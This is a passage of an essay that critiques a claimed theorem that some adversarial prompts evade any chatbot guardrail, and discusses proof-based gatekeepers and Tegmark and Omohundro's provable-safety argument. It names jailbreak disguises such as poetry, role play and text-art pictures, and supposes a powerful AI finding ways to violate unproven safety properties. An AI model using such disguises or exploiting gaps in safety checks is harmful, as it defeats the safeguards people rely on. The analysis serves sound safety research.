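The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Imagine a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds an accepted proof that no program of up to a million bits outputs some prompt x, and then prints x. Suppose the fixed part of this program takes 10,000 bits. Writing down one million takes only 20 more, so the program is far shorter than a million bits. If it ever printed x, it would itself be a short program that outputs x, and the proven statement would be false. A sound checker therefore never accepts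 such a proof. But there are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of all but finitely many blocked prompts.

This result is correct, but it concerns how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether the prompt gets past the policy. The policy blocks x by definition. Vassilev nevertheless concludes that some adversarial prompts evade any policy.

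This doesn't follow. Suppose a chatbot accepts only ten fixed questions, for which people have written harmless answers, and blocks every other prompt. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, yet no prompt can make it do anything harmful. The version of the theorem for prompts of limited length has a further problem, because in one of its two cases the statement that the checker can't prove is false, so it isn't an unprovable truth.

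Vassilev's conclusion may still be right about the guardrails on today's chatbots, which have to interpret unrestricted language. He describes many ways of disguising a harmful request, such as poetry, role play and pictures made of text characters. He sensibly advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds, and the case for doing so doesn't depend on a theorem.

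Vassilev doesn't discuss either of the proposals to prove AI systems safe, and his theorem doesn't refute them. A gatekeeper that requires proofs can work even if some truths can't be proved. It blocks any safe action that has no proof, which makes the system less useful but no less safe.

Unprovable truths weaken an argument that Tegmark and Omohundro make for their proposal. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI system may find. This is right in principle for an isolated computer with an exact description, because one could prove safety by checking every state. But even a small memory has too many states to check, so a safe computer may have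 no proof short enough for anyone to find. For a machine in the physical world, the axioms may omit the fact that makes it safe. Without an axiom about the brakes, nobody can prove that the car in the guard example will stop, even if its brakes work.
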